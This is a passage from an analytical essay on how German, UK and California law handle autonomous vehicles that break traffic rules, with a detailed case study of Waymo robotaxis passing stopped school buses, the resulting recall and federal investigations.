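German law is the most specific about what a car should do when it can continue only by breaking a rule. Under section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, a vehicle with an autonomous driving function must be able to comply with traffic rules by itself. If it can't continue without violating them, it must make a minimal-risk stop. It then suggests possible manoeuvres to a human "technical supervisor", who decides whether to approve one. A car stuck behind a van at a solid line would therefore wait and propose crossing the line to the supervisor. Halder and colleagues recommend a similar approval step for planned violations.

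Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must pose an "acceptably low risk" of committing infractions. This test applies to the vehicle as a whole, so an occasional violation doesn't disqualify it. The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles meant to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An authorised company is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the authorities can fine that company or suspend the authorisation. UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping requires an active system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it is operating.

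#### California's permit rules

In California, a manufacturer needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to put driverless cars into service. The department's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to certify that it designed the system to comply with the state's Vehicle Code and local ordinances, "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the occupants or other road users.

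The exception would cover a car that swerves over a solid line to avoid a child, but not one that crosses the line to save its passenger five minutes. It applies to what the manufacturer certifies about the design, and its wording does not change the Vehicle Code, so an officer could presumably still report the swerve as a violation. If so, California allows manufacturers to build cars that will sometimes commit justified violations, and leaves it to people to judge each one afterwards.

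Until July 2026, police in California could not cite a driverless car. The DMV told the Los Angeles Times (*Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, 2026) that existing citations had to go to a licensed person. In 2025, officers in San Bruno saw a robotaxi make an illegal U-turn and found no one in the driver's seat.

An officer who observes such a violation may now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, requires the notice to identify the alleged violation, its date, time and location, and the car's licence plate. The manufacturer has 72 hours to forward the notice to the DMV. The notice doesn't create a presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it.

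That section of the statute sets no fine, but the DMV can restrict the manufacturer's permit, for example by reducing the size of its fleet, limiting the hours or area of operation, or requiring a person on board. If the cars pose an imminent hazard, it can suspend the permit immediately. These powers fit the problem better than a fine of a few hundred dollars, which a large company could treat as a running cost. A restriction can keep the software off the roads where it goes wrong. From 2028, another state law will allow local authorities to impose penalties of up to $10,000 if a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

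The new rules also contain a contrary-to-duty obligation. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars by sending the manufacturer an electronic message. No further cars may enter, and any car inside must leave. A car that enters anyway breaks the first rule and must then leave under the second. Software that only barred cars from entering would have no instruction for this car.

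California requires each car to have a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. This requirement doesn't cover a car that runs a red light without a collision. An investigator judging whether the car was justified may therefore depend on what data the manufacturer chose to keep.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

The best-documented violations of 2025 and 2026 involve school buses and robotaxis from Waymo, which Alphabet owns. US states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and to stay stopped until the lights stop flashing and the arm retracts.

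On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA listed only this incident but considered earlier ones highly likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

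More cases soon came from Austin, Texas, where bus cameras had recorded them. In a letter, a school district listed 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, then asked the company whether it had done so, whether it had a software fix and whether it would file a recall.

#### A conflict between two priorities

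Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way, although the bus's lights were still flashing.

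Staying stopped should have taken precedence over getting out of the way. The mistake resembles what happens when a programmer omits a priority between two traffic rules, but it isn't evidence that Waymo's cars use deontic classes. The recall report describes the behaviour and the software's priorities in general terms, and a cost function or a trained model could have produced the same result.

The feature for priority vehicles existed before the problem, but the cars began to drive on only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. The software then more often classified the car as being in a bus's way. A wrong priority between two considerations can stay hidden for a long time if they rarely apply at the same time, and an update to a different part of the system can expose it. Engineers who test compliance only when they change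 the rules would miss this.

Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the recall. The new software no longer prioritises avoiding obstruction over staying stopped for a school bus. The company knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and reported no collisions.

#### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The violations continued. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January 2026 the Austin district had documented 23 incidents and Atlanta's schools nine. One of them, on 12 January, had a different cause from the one in the recall.

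According to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an unoccupied Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up pupils in Austin. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

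On these facts, the software may have applied the right rule to a false fact, since the car could have driven on if the bus's signals had been off. The ranking of rules was therefore not the obvious problem. A person supplied the false fact, which weakens the case for having cars hand difficult cases to people. Germany's technical supervisor could make the same mistake. Manufacturers could reduce the risk by requiring a second confirmation when a wrong "no" to a question like "Are the signals on?" could endanger children and a wrong "yes" would only delay the car by another minute.

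The remote assistant's mistake might excuse the car's software, but it doesn't excuse the company in the same way, because the company designed a system in which one wrong answer was enough to make the car break a rule.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo has argued that its cars do better around school buses than people do. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes its chief safety officer referring to more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. People drive far more cars past Austin's buses than Waymo does, so a fair comparison would need violations per encounter, not totals. The company also said its cars safely handle thousands of encounters a week, but that figure covers the whole country.

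Even if Waymo's cars took these actions less often than human drivers do, that would not make any of the actions lawful. A lower rate would matter for whether the cars should be on the road, which is closer to what a permit authority decides. It could be decisive under the UK's "acceptably low risk" test.

#### Did the remedy work?

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). The agency will examine what caused the later incidents and whether the remedy was adequate, but it has not concluded that the remedy failed.

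The timing alone doesn't settle the question. Waymo didn't deploy the faulty release widely until mid-September 2025, so the period before the remedy lasted about two months, while the period after it had lasted nearly a year when NHTSA opened the query. More incidents could have happened in the longer period even if the rate had fallen sharply. The remote assistant's answer in January also shows that at least one later incident had a cause the update wasn't meant to remove.

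Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March, as Bot Mutiny reported in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). This is some evidence of improvement, but schools close for much of the summer, and a citation requires somebody to notice the violation and act on it. The first event that Waymo traced to the faulty software, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring. NHTSA will need such monitoring records, and the number of school buses the cars met before and after the update, to establish whether the software now keeps the cars stopped.
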